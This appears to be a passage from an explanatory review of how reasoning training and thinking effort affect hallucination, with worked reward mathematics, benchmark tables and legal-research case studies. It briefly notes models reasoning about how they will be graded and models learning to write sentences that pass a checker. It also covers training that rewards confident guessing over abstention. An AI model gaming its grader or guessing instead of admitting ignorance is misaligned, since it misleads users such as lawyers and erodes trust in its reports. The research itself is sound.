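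Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They add that wrong answers appear earlier in longer traces, but they measure position as a share of the trace's length. On SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. The high-effort traces were over eight times as long on average, so the wrong answer probably appeared after about three times as many tokens. This measure therefore does not show that the model commits to an answer sooner.

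*PhantomBench* (2026) also complicates the idea that longer reasoning causes false answers. It found that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models on questions where a model has no knowledge to recall, but that gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. The comparison between effort levels is uncertain because many of gpt-oss-20b's longer traces ran past the token limit.

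### A limit on what thinking can add

Zhao and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a mathematical bound. Suppose a user asks what day in 2019 a court issued an obscure decision, and nothing in the question makes one day more likely than another. A is the correct answer, and m is the number of possible answers, here 365. Zhao and colleagues measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

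1. Before the model answers, the uncertainty about A is log₂ m bits. For 365 days that is 8.5 bits.
2. The weights may contain some information about A from training. Call this amount I. It is 0 if they contain nothing relevant, and 8.5 bits if they settle the date.
3. Without tools, the model produces its trace from the question and the weights alone, and its final answer from the question and the trace. The true date can affect them only through the weights, so neither can contain more than I bits about it. This is the data-processing inequality.
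4. For someone who has seen the final answer, at least log₂ m − I bits of uncertainty about A therefore remain.
5. That uncertainty also has an upper limit. Whether the final answer is right is worth at most 1 bit. If it is right, nothing remains uncertain, and if it is wrong, at most log₂ m bits do. If P is the probability of an error, the total is at most 1 + P × log₂ m.
6. It follows that log₂ m − I ≤ 1 + P × log₂ m. Rearranging gives Fano's inequality:

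P ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

If the weights contain nothing about the date, I is 0 and the model must be wrong at least 88% of the time, however long it thinks. This bound is loose, since a random guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, log₂ m is 1 and the bound is useless because it allows P to be zero.

The formula counts abstentions as errors, so accuracy in the example can be at most 12%. A model that attempts 60% of such questions must give wrong answers to at least 48% of all the questions, and one that attempts 90% must give wrong answers to at least 78%. The finding that longer thinking makes a model attempt more questions comes from the experiments, not the mathematics.

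### Why the two sides are compatible

The bound depends on I, the information in the weights, and not on how much of that information a direct answer uses. If the weights determine the date of the court decision, I is 8.5 bits and the bound allows a model to be right every time. The model might still need to think before it gives the right date. Thinking would then help it use information already in the weights, without adding any.

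Zhao and colleagues call a question compute-limited if the model has enough information but fails to use it, and information-limited if the information is missing or weak. On its own, this distinction could explain almost any result, because one could call a question compute-limited whenever thinking helped. The passage tests provide an independent check because they measure encoding with thinking off. If the distinction is right, thinking should help mainly with facts that pass those tests. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of encoded facts but only 5% to 20% of the others, as the distinction predicts.

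Most of the evidence that thinking improves recall comes from comparing a model with thinking on and off, while most of the evidence against it comes from adding effort to a model that was already thinking. A short reasoning trace may be enough to recall most of the facts that thinking can help with. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA doubled when thinking was turned on, with an average of 477 reasoning tokens.

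The bound probably doesn't fully explain why further effort adds so little. With thinking on, GPT-5 still failed to recall 12% of the Wikipedia facts, although it had encoded them in its weights. Better training for recall might help with those facts, as it did for gpt-oss-20b on trivia, even if a longer trace does not.

Giving a model more information has a clearer effect. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions that require hard-to-find documents. With a search tool, more reasoning effort raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its hallucination ratio from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left its accuracy unchanged and raised its hallucination ratio by over 10 points. o3 also relied on the overruled *Chevron* decision because it lacked information, so more thinking could not have corrected the error.

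## Whether reasoning training makes models guess more

Reasoning training, unlike turning thinking on or off, changes a model's weights, and it can change how often the model answers when it is unsure. Premise 3 is that extra wrong guesses do not cancel out the gain in recall. Whether that is true depends partly on what the training rewards.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and takes away L points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

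p − L(1 − p)

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when

p > L / (1 + L)

When a wrong answer loses no points (L = 0), the threshold is 0, and any guess with some chance of being right beats "I don't know". A model should answer even if it can only guess the date of a court decision by picking one of 365 days at random. When a wrong answer loses 3 points (L = 3), the threshold is 75%. The random guess then loses 2.99 points on average, a model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.6, and one that is right 80% of the time gains 0.2.

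Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that L = 0 is the normal case. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may rate an abstention below an answer that contains errors. Tuning a model to do well on such tests in effect tunes it to guess. *Nature* published a version of the argument as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

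Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is the same formula solved for L. A target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, and a target of 0.75 gives 3 (they mistakenly print 2).

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces many errors to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The date of an obscure court decision is the same kind of fact.

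Chat models also guess when they don't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Reasoning training does apply the incentive very directly, though. Suppose a model answers a factual question eight times during training, with one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions. The formula for the advantage, which sets whether training makes an output more or less likely, gives these values:

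| Output | Reward, L = 0 | Advantage, L = 0 | Reward, L = 3 | Advantage, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1) | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +1.44 |
| Wrong (4) | 0 | −0.38 | −3 | −0.98 |
| "I don't know" (3) | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.83 |

With no penalty (L = 0), a single lucky guess among the eight answers makes the model less likely to abstain, but with a penalty of 3 (L = 3) the model becomes more likely to abstain. If none of the eight answers is right, the model learns nothing at L = 0 and still becomes more likely to abstain at L = 3.

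Developers mostly apply these rewards to mathematics and code, so they would make models guess more on questions of fact only if the habit of always answering carried over. Ravikumar (2026) collects some evidence that it does in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, training on school arithmetic made models more likely to call software tools that were not available, although the training involved no tools. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, though that average covers only two pairs of models.

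### The rates OpenAI published

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, April 2025) reports hallucination rates for three of OpenAI's reasoning models on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. All figures are percentages.

| Model | SimpleQA, accuracy | SimpleQA, hallucination | PersonQA, accuracy | PersonQA, hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 44 | 47 | 16 |
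| o3 | 49 | 51 | 59 | 33 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 36 | 48 |

If these figures are shares of all the questions, o1 abstained on 37% of PersonQA and o3 on only 8%. Per hundred questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. It is therefore the better model only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 0.71 times the credit for a right one. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more accurate and more inaccurate ones. It attributed o4-mini's errors to the model's smaller size and said that the cause of the difference between o1 and o3 needed more research.

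The table shows that a newer reasoning model can guess more than an older one. It cannot show whether reasoning models hallucinate more than chat models, because all three models in it are reasoning models.

The earlier models are no longer in production, and OpenAI's next generation did better. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four models on the kinds of requests users send to ChatGPT. OpenAI describes gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3.

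| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (chat) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main (chat) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking (reasoning) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The older reasoning model and the older chat model made errors at about the same rate. In the GPT-5 generation, the reasoning model's error rate was less than half the chat model's. It also made more correct claims, so it did not reduce its error rate by saying less. But the models could search the web, so the gap may reflect better searching rather than fewer guesses from memory.

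Zhao and colleagues found that, without tools, thinking doubled GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA and cut its hallucination ratio. Premise 3 therefore holds for GPT-5 with thinking on, but it fails for o3 compared with o1 where errors have serious consequences, as in legal research. This suggests that particular training choices cause the extra guessing, and that developers can avoid it.

Models still take into account how they are graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on traces in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded.

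### Models before and after reasoning training

Two studies comparing reasoning models with the chat or base models they came from seem to contradict each other. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, tested twelve models in six groups and found much more hallucination after reasoning training. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, sorted twelve pairs of models by training recipe and concluded that the full recipe reduces hallucination.

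Full reasoning training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates long reasoning traces, followed by reinforcement learning. Some developers use only one of these stages. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, that Yao and colleagues measured.

| Recipe | Pairs | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
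| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

These are changes in accuracy, and Yao and colleagues treat higher accuracy as less hallucination. That is risky because accuracy and hallucination can rise together. In OpenAI's figures, o3 was 12 points more accurate than o1 on PersonQA but hallucinated twice as often. A model that abstained less after training could produce the gains in the top row while also making more errors.

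One of the four pairs in that row is Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. Both runs use the same weights, so this pair measures the effect of writing a reasoning trace, not of reasoning training.

The largest losses also look like something other than guessing. MiMo-7B fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA after reinforcement learning alone. Yao and colleagues found that models given only half of the training process often got stuck repeating the same flawed reasoning. Those trained only with reinforcement learning also tended to give final answers that didn't match their reasoning traces. These problems can lower a model's score substantially even if it is no more willing to guess.

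Li and Ng used different tests. TruthfulQA and HalluQA ask questions that tempt a model into a falsehood, and a judge model decides whether each answer is truthful. HaluEval-QA shows a question with two candidate answers and asks which is correct. Both studies included DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and here the results point in opposite directions:

| Test | Study | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, accuracy | Yao and colleagues | 23.8% | 28.5% |
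| TriviaQA, accuracy | Yao and colleagues | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers | Li and Ng | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HalluQA, truthful answers | Li and Ng | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| HaluEval-QA, accuracy | Li and Ng | 70.6% | 51.8% |

More guessing could explain part of the conflict. TruthfulQA gives credit for truthfully declining to commit to an answer, according to Ravikumar, while an abstention on SimpleQA counts against accuracy. If R1 abstains less than V3, it could score higher on SimpleQA and lower on TruthfulQA even if both models know the same things. Neither set of scores separates abstentions from errors, so this explanation is speculative.

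It cannot explain the results on HaluEval-QA, which asks for a choice between two answers. R1 did about as well as chance, which would be 50%. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output, scored 11.6%. A model that simply didn't know the answers would not score that far below chance, so many of the replies must have been in an unusable form, or the model must have consistently picked the wrong answer. Li and Ng read 200 questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and attributed most of R1's errors to faulty reasoning steps.

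Both studies found that models like this one, which developers make by fine-tuning on another model's reasoning traces, generally do worse on facts.

Li and Ng also offer a theoretical explanation, in which a model that always gives the same wrong answer earns 0 on every output, so training has no signal to correct it. That would explain why an existing error survives training, but not why new ones appear. They also argue that a model must keep its outputs varied to find rare right answers, and that varied outputs contain more falsehoods. However, Hu and colleagues cite several studies in which reinforcement learning made outputs less varied.

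Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, reviewed 58 sources for evidence that some change to a model improves its reasoning and makes it less reliable on facts. None of the sources showed this while holding everything else fixed. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, for example, the training data, the rewards and the optimisation method all vary along with the recipe. Yu and colleagues stress that this leaves the trade-off unresolved and does not establish that there is no harm. They want an experiment that starts several training runs from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and changes only the reward.

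### False facts that earn a reward

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, followed individual false statements through a training run and found a way that reasoning training can put errors into a model's weights.

The reward depends on the final answer, but the update applies to the trace as well. In one illustration, a model considers whether Mount Everest is in Arizona, rejects the idea and answers the question correctly. Training then makes the entire trace more likely, including the sentence about Arizona.

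Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models, the largest with 30 billion weights, on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and QuALITY. QuALITY covers stories and articles, which the models first learned through extra pretraining. The experiment then had four steps:

1. For each training question that a model got right only some of the time, they picked one correct output at random.
2. GPT-4.1-mini extracted a false statement from its trace, checking against the story or against web sources.
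3. GPT-4.1-mini turned the statement into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement and three plausible alternatives as the options.
4. They put this question to copies of the model saved at eight points during training.

The memorisation score of a false statement is

m = average recall after the update − recall just before it

where recall is 1 if the model picks the false statement and 0 if it does not. Suppose a model did not pick "Arizona" before the update, but did so at two of the five later checkpoints. Then m = 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, or 40 points. For comparison, Atmakuru and Goyal also scored false statements from traces on questions outside the training set, which earned no reward. These are the average scores in points:

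| Dataset | Rewarded false statements | Unrewarded false statements |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 5.66 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA | 4.01 | −0.13 |
| Average | 4.83 | 0.17 |

A rise of about five points is modest for any one statement, but there are many statements. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the traces contained a factual error, depending on the model and dataset. The effect appeared in all six models on both datasets, and a second pass through the training data did not remove it.

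On TriviaQA, models memorised false statements they had retracted almost exactly as strongly as those they had let stand. The memorisation effect was also larger for harder questions, probably because rare correct outputs get a larger advantage, which reinforces everything in them more strongly.

The training also made models abstain less. When Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the alternatives with "None of the above", the share of cases where models chose it fell by 7.23 points on average after training that rewarded the false statement. Adding the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model lowered the memorisation score on QuALITY by only 0.52 points.

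This evidence has limits. Atmakuru and Goyal point out that picking a false statement from a list is not the same as volunteering it, although they found that the probability of generating the rewarded statements rose too. The unrewarded statements came from questions the models never practised, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the reward from the effect of practising the topic. The models also still improved overall, with accuracy on unseen questions rising by 3.2% on TriviaQA and 8.9% on QuALITY after two passes.

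That last result is a reason for caution about accuracy scores, because a model can learn to answer more questions correctly while also learning false statements that the test doesn't cover. The problem probably matters less for training on mathematics and code, where reasoning traces contain few claims about the world. It would matter more for training on questions about statutes and cases.

### Rewards for abstaining

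The most direct remedy is to reward abstentions more than wrong answers, either by penalising errors or by giving partial credit for "I don't know". The two methods are equivalent in group-based training because the algorithm rescales the rewards within each group. For example, rewards of 1, 0.75 and 0 for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers produce exactly the same advantages as rewards of 1, 0 and −3.

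Giving a model credit for abstaining may lead it to abstain when it would have been right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility: Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests how this trade-off varies with the size of the credit, and reports that a moderate credit cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. The experiments included competition-style mathematics, where a model that doesn't know the answer has usually failed to work it out. Teaching a model to abstain when it has forgotten a case citation may be harder.

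Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model with 3 billion weights to recognise questions that have no answer. One of their examples asks for the value of x² + y but never defines y. About 30% of the training questions were unanswerable. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
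| Unanswerable | None exists | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if the model also identifies what is missing |

Liang and colleagues report that the model became much better at declining unanswerable questions without getting worse at answerable ones. They found it competitive with DeepSeek-R1 on the unanswerable questions.

However, their reward would not stop a model from inventing a case. On an answerable question, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns −1, so once a model identifies a question as answerable, guessing always scores higher than abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right. A model trained this way might well detect that a client has left out the date on which a complaint was served, but the reward would not encourage it to abstain when it cannot recall whether the deadline is 20 or 21 days.

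Developers also have little commercial reason to accept lower accuracy as long as public rankings ignore abstentions. Ravikumar argues that benchmarks should report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and cites an index with a fixed penalty of 1 on which only three of 36 models scored above zero.

### Checks on each step

Rewarding abstention does not address false statements in a reasoning trace that ends in the right answer. Addressing those requires checking the trace itself during training.

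Li and Ng's method, FSPO, splits the trace into sentences. A separate model compares each sentence with passages from Wikipedia and scores it +1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The average score forms part of the output's reward. The method then adjusts the advantage sentence by sentence. If a correct output has an advantage of +1.73, a false sentence in it gets −1.73, so training makes that sentence less likely. In a wrong output with an advantage of −0.58, a true sentence gets +0.58.

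Li and Ng used FSPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. The model's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, its HaluEval-QA score from 48.0% to 83.0%, and its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 35.7% to 75.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning would probably have produced much of the gain in mathematics, so the comparison with the untrained model overstates the benefit of FSPO. Li and Ng also compared FSPO with two simpler versions trained on the same data, one that rewarded only the answer and one that added factuality to the overall reward without adjusting individual sentences. FSPO scored higher than both on HaluEval-QA and mathematics.

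The method needs a reliable passage for every factual question. More data did not always help, as accuracy in mathematics fell and the HaluEval-QA results were mediocre with 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar method, FaithRL, for small models that answer questions from a supplied text. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the program cuts the trace just before it and has the model continue from there. The training can then compare two traces that are identical up to the error. Compared with the best alternative, FaithRL raised answer accuracy by 7.29% and the share of answers that the text supports by 1.73% across several models. Rewarding only the outcome made the traces less faithful to the text.

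Nie and colleagues also tested whether a false step matters when the answer is right. They had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on such steps, and two small models then gave unfaithful answers 59% and 49% of the time. These rates are high partly because the team kept only the question that caused the most errors out of five written for each step. Still, the result fits Atmakuru and Goyal's finding that the rest of a trace can still be harmful when the answer is correct.

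Checking every sentence takes a lot of computation when traces run to thousands of tokens. Atmakuru and Goyal warn that a model that loses reward for every false statement may stop proposing ideas and rejecting them, which is part of what makes reasoning effective in mathematics. The checker can also be wrong, and a model may learn to write sentences that pass the check but don't help answer the question. Nie and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this.

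### Reinforcement learning on legal tasks

All of these methods need something to check an answer or a sentence against, which open legal questions rarely have. A program can confirm that a deadline is 7 July 2025, but not that a non-compete clause is unreasonable, because two competent lawyers may disagree and a court may not have decided the point. Even a professor's model answer can go out of date, as LEXam's answer on Article 176 did.

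As a fallback, a developer can reward a model for predicting the outcomes of decided cases, which a program can check. But if a case has only two possible outcomes, a blind guess is right about half the time. A reasoning trace that invents a precedent and reaches the right outcome by luck would earn the full reward, and the model might memorise the invented precedent.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) compares this kind of reward with a more detailed one. One version of Gemma-3-4B was rewarded only for correctly predicting the court's final order. Another was rewarded for how well its reasoning trace scored on a rubric built from a tree of the legal issues. A model judge computed both rewards.

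| Model | Rubric score |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B before training | 4.02 |
| Trained on the final order | 4.31 |
| Trained on the rubric | 4.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B, without this training | 4.82 |

The rubric-trained model scored higher on the rubric, as expected. More surprisingly, it also predicted the final order more accurately than the model trained specifically to predict it. For law, rewarding the steps may work better than rewarding only the result, although this evidence comes from one small model. Neither score measures how often a model hallucinates, so the gains do not show whether the trained model invented fewer statutes or cases.

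*Unilaw-R1* (2025) includes factual accuracy in the reward. A model judge assesses each response for logic and legal validity, including whether the article numbers and the content of cited provisions match the official texts. But the judge relies on its own legal abilities, so if it makes the same mistake about an article as the model in training, it will reward that mistake. The accompanying test consists of single-choice and multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer correctly without citing anything.

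*LegalΔ* (2025) adds a reward for information gain, which is roughly how much the reasoning trace adds over answering directly. The reported benefits include greater confidence and better reasoning. Greater confidence is a doubtful benefit on factual questions, since longer reasoning also made gpt-oss-20b confident in the wrong year for a computer scientist's fellowship.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a stricter check. The model translates legal rules into formal code, and a verifier supplies the reward using test cases drawn from legal commentary and worked examples. For the federal deadline, a test might give 13 June 2025 as the date of service and require 7 July as the result. Code with a 20-day period would return 3 July and fail. Tests drawn from old sources may be out of date, though. One taken from a commentary written before December 2009 would reward the 20-day rule.

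## Accuracy about cases and statutes, with and without retrieval

Premise 4, that a model's weights contain the facts a professional needs, largely holds for encyclopedia facts, since GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. The premise is harder to meet in law, where a trial court's ruling may appear only once on the web, or only in a paid database. Legislatures and courts also change the law after a model's training ends, as the Supreme Court did when it overruled *Chevron*. Calderon and colleagues' passage test could measure how much case law a model has encoded, but they ran it only on Wikipedia.

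Tests without web search provide less direct evidence. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* tested 25 models on 262 questions about US immigration law, using marking criteria written by experts. The models met 64.0% of the criteria on established law but only 7.3% of those on rules from 2025 and 2026. The combined answers of all 25 models met about 29% of the criteria on recent rules. Premise 4 therefore holds for a good deal of settled immigration law but fails for recent changes. Some of these models were probably trained on text from 2025, so a new rule may also have to appear many times in the training data before a model learns it.

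### Five kinds of legal error

Missing knowledge is only one cause of legal errors, and more reasoning could correct some kinds but not others.

| Error | Example | What more reasoning could do |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | A litigant in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist | Help the model recall a real case or decide to abstain, but not confirm that a case exists |
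| Real authority misdescribed | A brief cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* on proving the exact content and origin of a defamatory statement, which the decision does not discuss | Correct the error if the weights or the prompt contain what the case decided |
| Superseded law | o3 treated *Chevron* as good law | Nothing if the law changed after training; perhaps help if the weights contain both versions |
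| Wrong jurisdiction | A model gives a defendant in a California state court the federal 21 days to answer, instead of California's 30 | Correct the error if the weights contain both rules |
| Correct law wrongly applied | A model knows the 21-day period and the holiday rule but still answers 4 July | Correct the error, because the model already has every fact it needs |

The *Graham* and *Blackwell* examples come from real filings that *Who Checks the Citations?* collected.

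Misdescribed cases are harder to catch than invented ones because the citation leads to a real decision. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants complained of fabricated quotations in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool and filed a corrected version the next day, which removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

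### Measured rates

Early studies found high hallucination rates. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues asked chat models about federal court cases and measured rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). In 2025, Magesh and colleagues reported rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools, which use retrieval, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. The two studies asked different questions, so the difference between their rates does not measure the benefit of retrieval.

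There are still few independent figures for the leading commercial tools. Vals AI compared three legal products with ChatGPT on 200 research questions in October 2025, but the study included none of the market leaders, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

More recent figures for invented citations are much lower. *Who Checks the Citations?* tested eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT on 92 legal drafting prompts, and checked more than 8,000 citations. A citation counted as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the volume and page. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release (mid-2024) and 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

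These rates count only the most obvious errors, since a real case cited for something it never decided passes the check. The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of citations. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would contain at least one hallucinated citation 22% of the time at GPT-4o's rate and 74% of the time at GPT-5.1's.

The experiment does not show that reasoning caused the rise between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Reasoning is off by default for developers who use GPT-5.1, so the model may have written these documents without a reasoning trace. Citing more obscure cases does not explain the rise either, because the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases of all.

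A reasoning model did do worse than two chat models in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026). A law school graduate checked every law and precedent that the models mentioned. These are the results for the prompts with the lowest error rates, which included example answers and legal provisions:

| Model | Mentions | False mentions | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
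| o3 | 552 | 126 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 166 | 17 | 10.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 18 | 5.1% |

o3 made far more claims about the law than the other two, as it did on OpenAI's questions about people. If each model wrote the same number of answers, o3 gave 88 more correct mentions than Claude 3 Opus and 108 more false ones. The comparison is unmatched, so the cause could be o3's general training rather than its reasoning.

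The type of source mattered more than the model. Across the study, 66.9% of mentions of precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of mentions of articles of law. One would expect this if the training text repeats major statutes often and most court decisions rarely.

None of these studies counts the false authorities that one model cites with thinking on and off. In the closest matched comparison in law, by Nagl and colleagues, thinking added about four points on short questions about German legal principles. Their grades combine knowledge with analysis, so the gain may not come from more accurate knowledge of the law.

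### How retrieval works and where it fails

A simple retrieval system works in five steps:

1. A program splits the legal documents into short passages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The same embedding model turns the user's question into a vector.
4. The program compares the question's vector with those of the passages and selects the closest few.
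5. The language model receives these passages with the question and writes an answer, usually with citations.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results, and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question "When must the company answer the complaint?" has the vector (0.6, 0.8), a passage on the deadline has (0.8, 0.6), and a passage on how to deliver the complaint has (0.96, 0.28). All three vectors have length 1. The deadline passage scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and the delivery passage scores 0.80, so the program ranks the deadline passage higher.

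In the same example, a system that doesn't also filter by date may retrieve the old federal rule, with its 20-day period, instead of the current one. The two rules are worded almost identically, so they would get almost the same vector.

The model can also misread the right document. The federal rule gives a defendant who agrees to waive formal service 60 days to answer the complaint, and a model might apply that period to one who has not waived it. According to *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), typical errors of this kind are misstating a case's holding and attributing a legal standard to the wrong authority.

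Finally, an answer can contain a claim that its source does not support. A model might correctly cite the rule for the 21 days and add that courts routinely grant an extra week. A lawyer who opens the citation will find the 21 days there and may not notice that the extra week is not in the rule.

In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) measured how much each part of a system contributes. They wrote 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each built around one of 4,876 passages from a guide for judges. They tested every combination of three embedding models and two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The table averages the results across the two language models.

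| Embedding model | Key passage retrieved | Answer correct | Answer supported by retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 76.5% | 91.5% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 74.0% | 87.0% |

Changing the embedding model moved the share of correct answers by up to 20 points, while changing the language model moved it by 1.6 points. Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval limits how well many legal AI systems can perform. Their company, Isaacus, makes an embedding model, Kanon 2 Embedder.

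"Ceiling" is too strong a word for these results. With Text Embedding 3 Large, the system retrieved the key passage for only 52% of questions but answered 76.5% correctly. At least 24.5% of all answers were therefore correct without that passage, either because another passage contained the law or because the model had learned it in training.

Butler and Butler also infer that bad retrieval causes hallucinations, since the models made more unsupported claims when retrieval was poor. But they count any answer that the retrieved text does not support as a hallucination, even if it is true. A model that received irrelevant passages and answered correctly from memory would raise the hallucination rate.

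The two language models were also about equally strong, so there was little room for their results to differ. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) compared eight systems that used a wider range of language models. The most reliable one combined GPT-5 with BM25, an older search method that matches words rather than vectors. Systems built on Llama3-8B, a small chat model, hallucinated in up to nearly half of their responses. Most of the hallucinations were single unsupported claims in otherwise sound answers. Both the language model and the search method matter, and which one looks more important depends on how much the tested versions of each differ.

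### Reasoning models that search

A simple retrieval system searches once, before the model starts to write. A reasoning model with search tools can read the results and search again if a rule turns out to be out of date. *Legal Research Bench*, by researchers at Vals AI (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 models from the first half of 2026 with search tools. Practising attorneys wrote the 413 questions about US law and the criteria that a correct answer must meet.

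In one question, a Virginia trucking company chose two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer. A finance company bought them and leased them to the trucking company. The trailers broke down and the manufacturer went bankrupt, so the trucking company stopped paying. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a business with this kind of lease must generally keep paying once it has accepted the goods. A model has to find that rule and then show that the lease qualifies, using facts such as who chose the trailers and whether the trucking company saw the purchase contract before signing the lease.

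An answer passes only if it meets every criterion (9.4 on average) and all its cited web addresses are valid. The partial score is the weighted share of criteria an answer meets. GPT-5.4 graded the answers and agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87.4% of criteria, slightly more often than the attorneys agreed with one another. Each model also answered once without tools.

| Model | Fully correct, no tools | Fully correct, tools | Partial score, no tools | Partial score, tools |
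|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7% | 42.9% | 63.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | 40.0% | 57.9% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.3% | 38.5% | 58.0% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.5% | 20.8% | 60.8% | 75.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.9% | 15.5% | 48.4% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.2% | 12.6% | 42.6% | 68.0% |

Without tools, even the best model was fully correct less than 9% of the time, although it met well over half of the criteria. The weights evidently contain much of the relevant law but rarely all of it. Tools raised the share of fully correct answers by an average of 22.5 points across the 13 models. Part of that gain could reflect the rule on web addresses, which are hard to recall, but the partial score also rose by 25.6 points.

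Drozdov and colleagues note that the strongest models lost the most without tools, and take this to mean that their advantage lies in finding and reading law rather than remembering it. The partial scores do not fit that reading. On these, Opus 4.8 lost 22.4 points, less than average, and still had the highest score without tools. Its drop in fully correct answers was the largest mainly because it had the most of them with tools.

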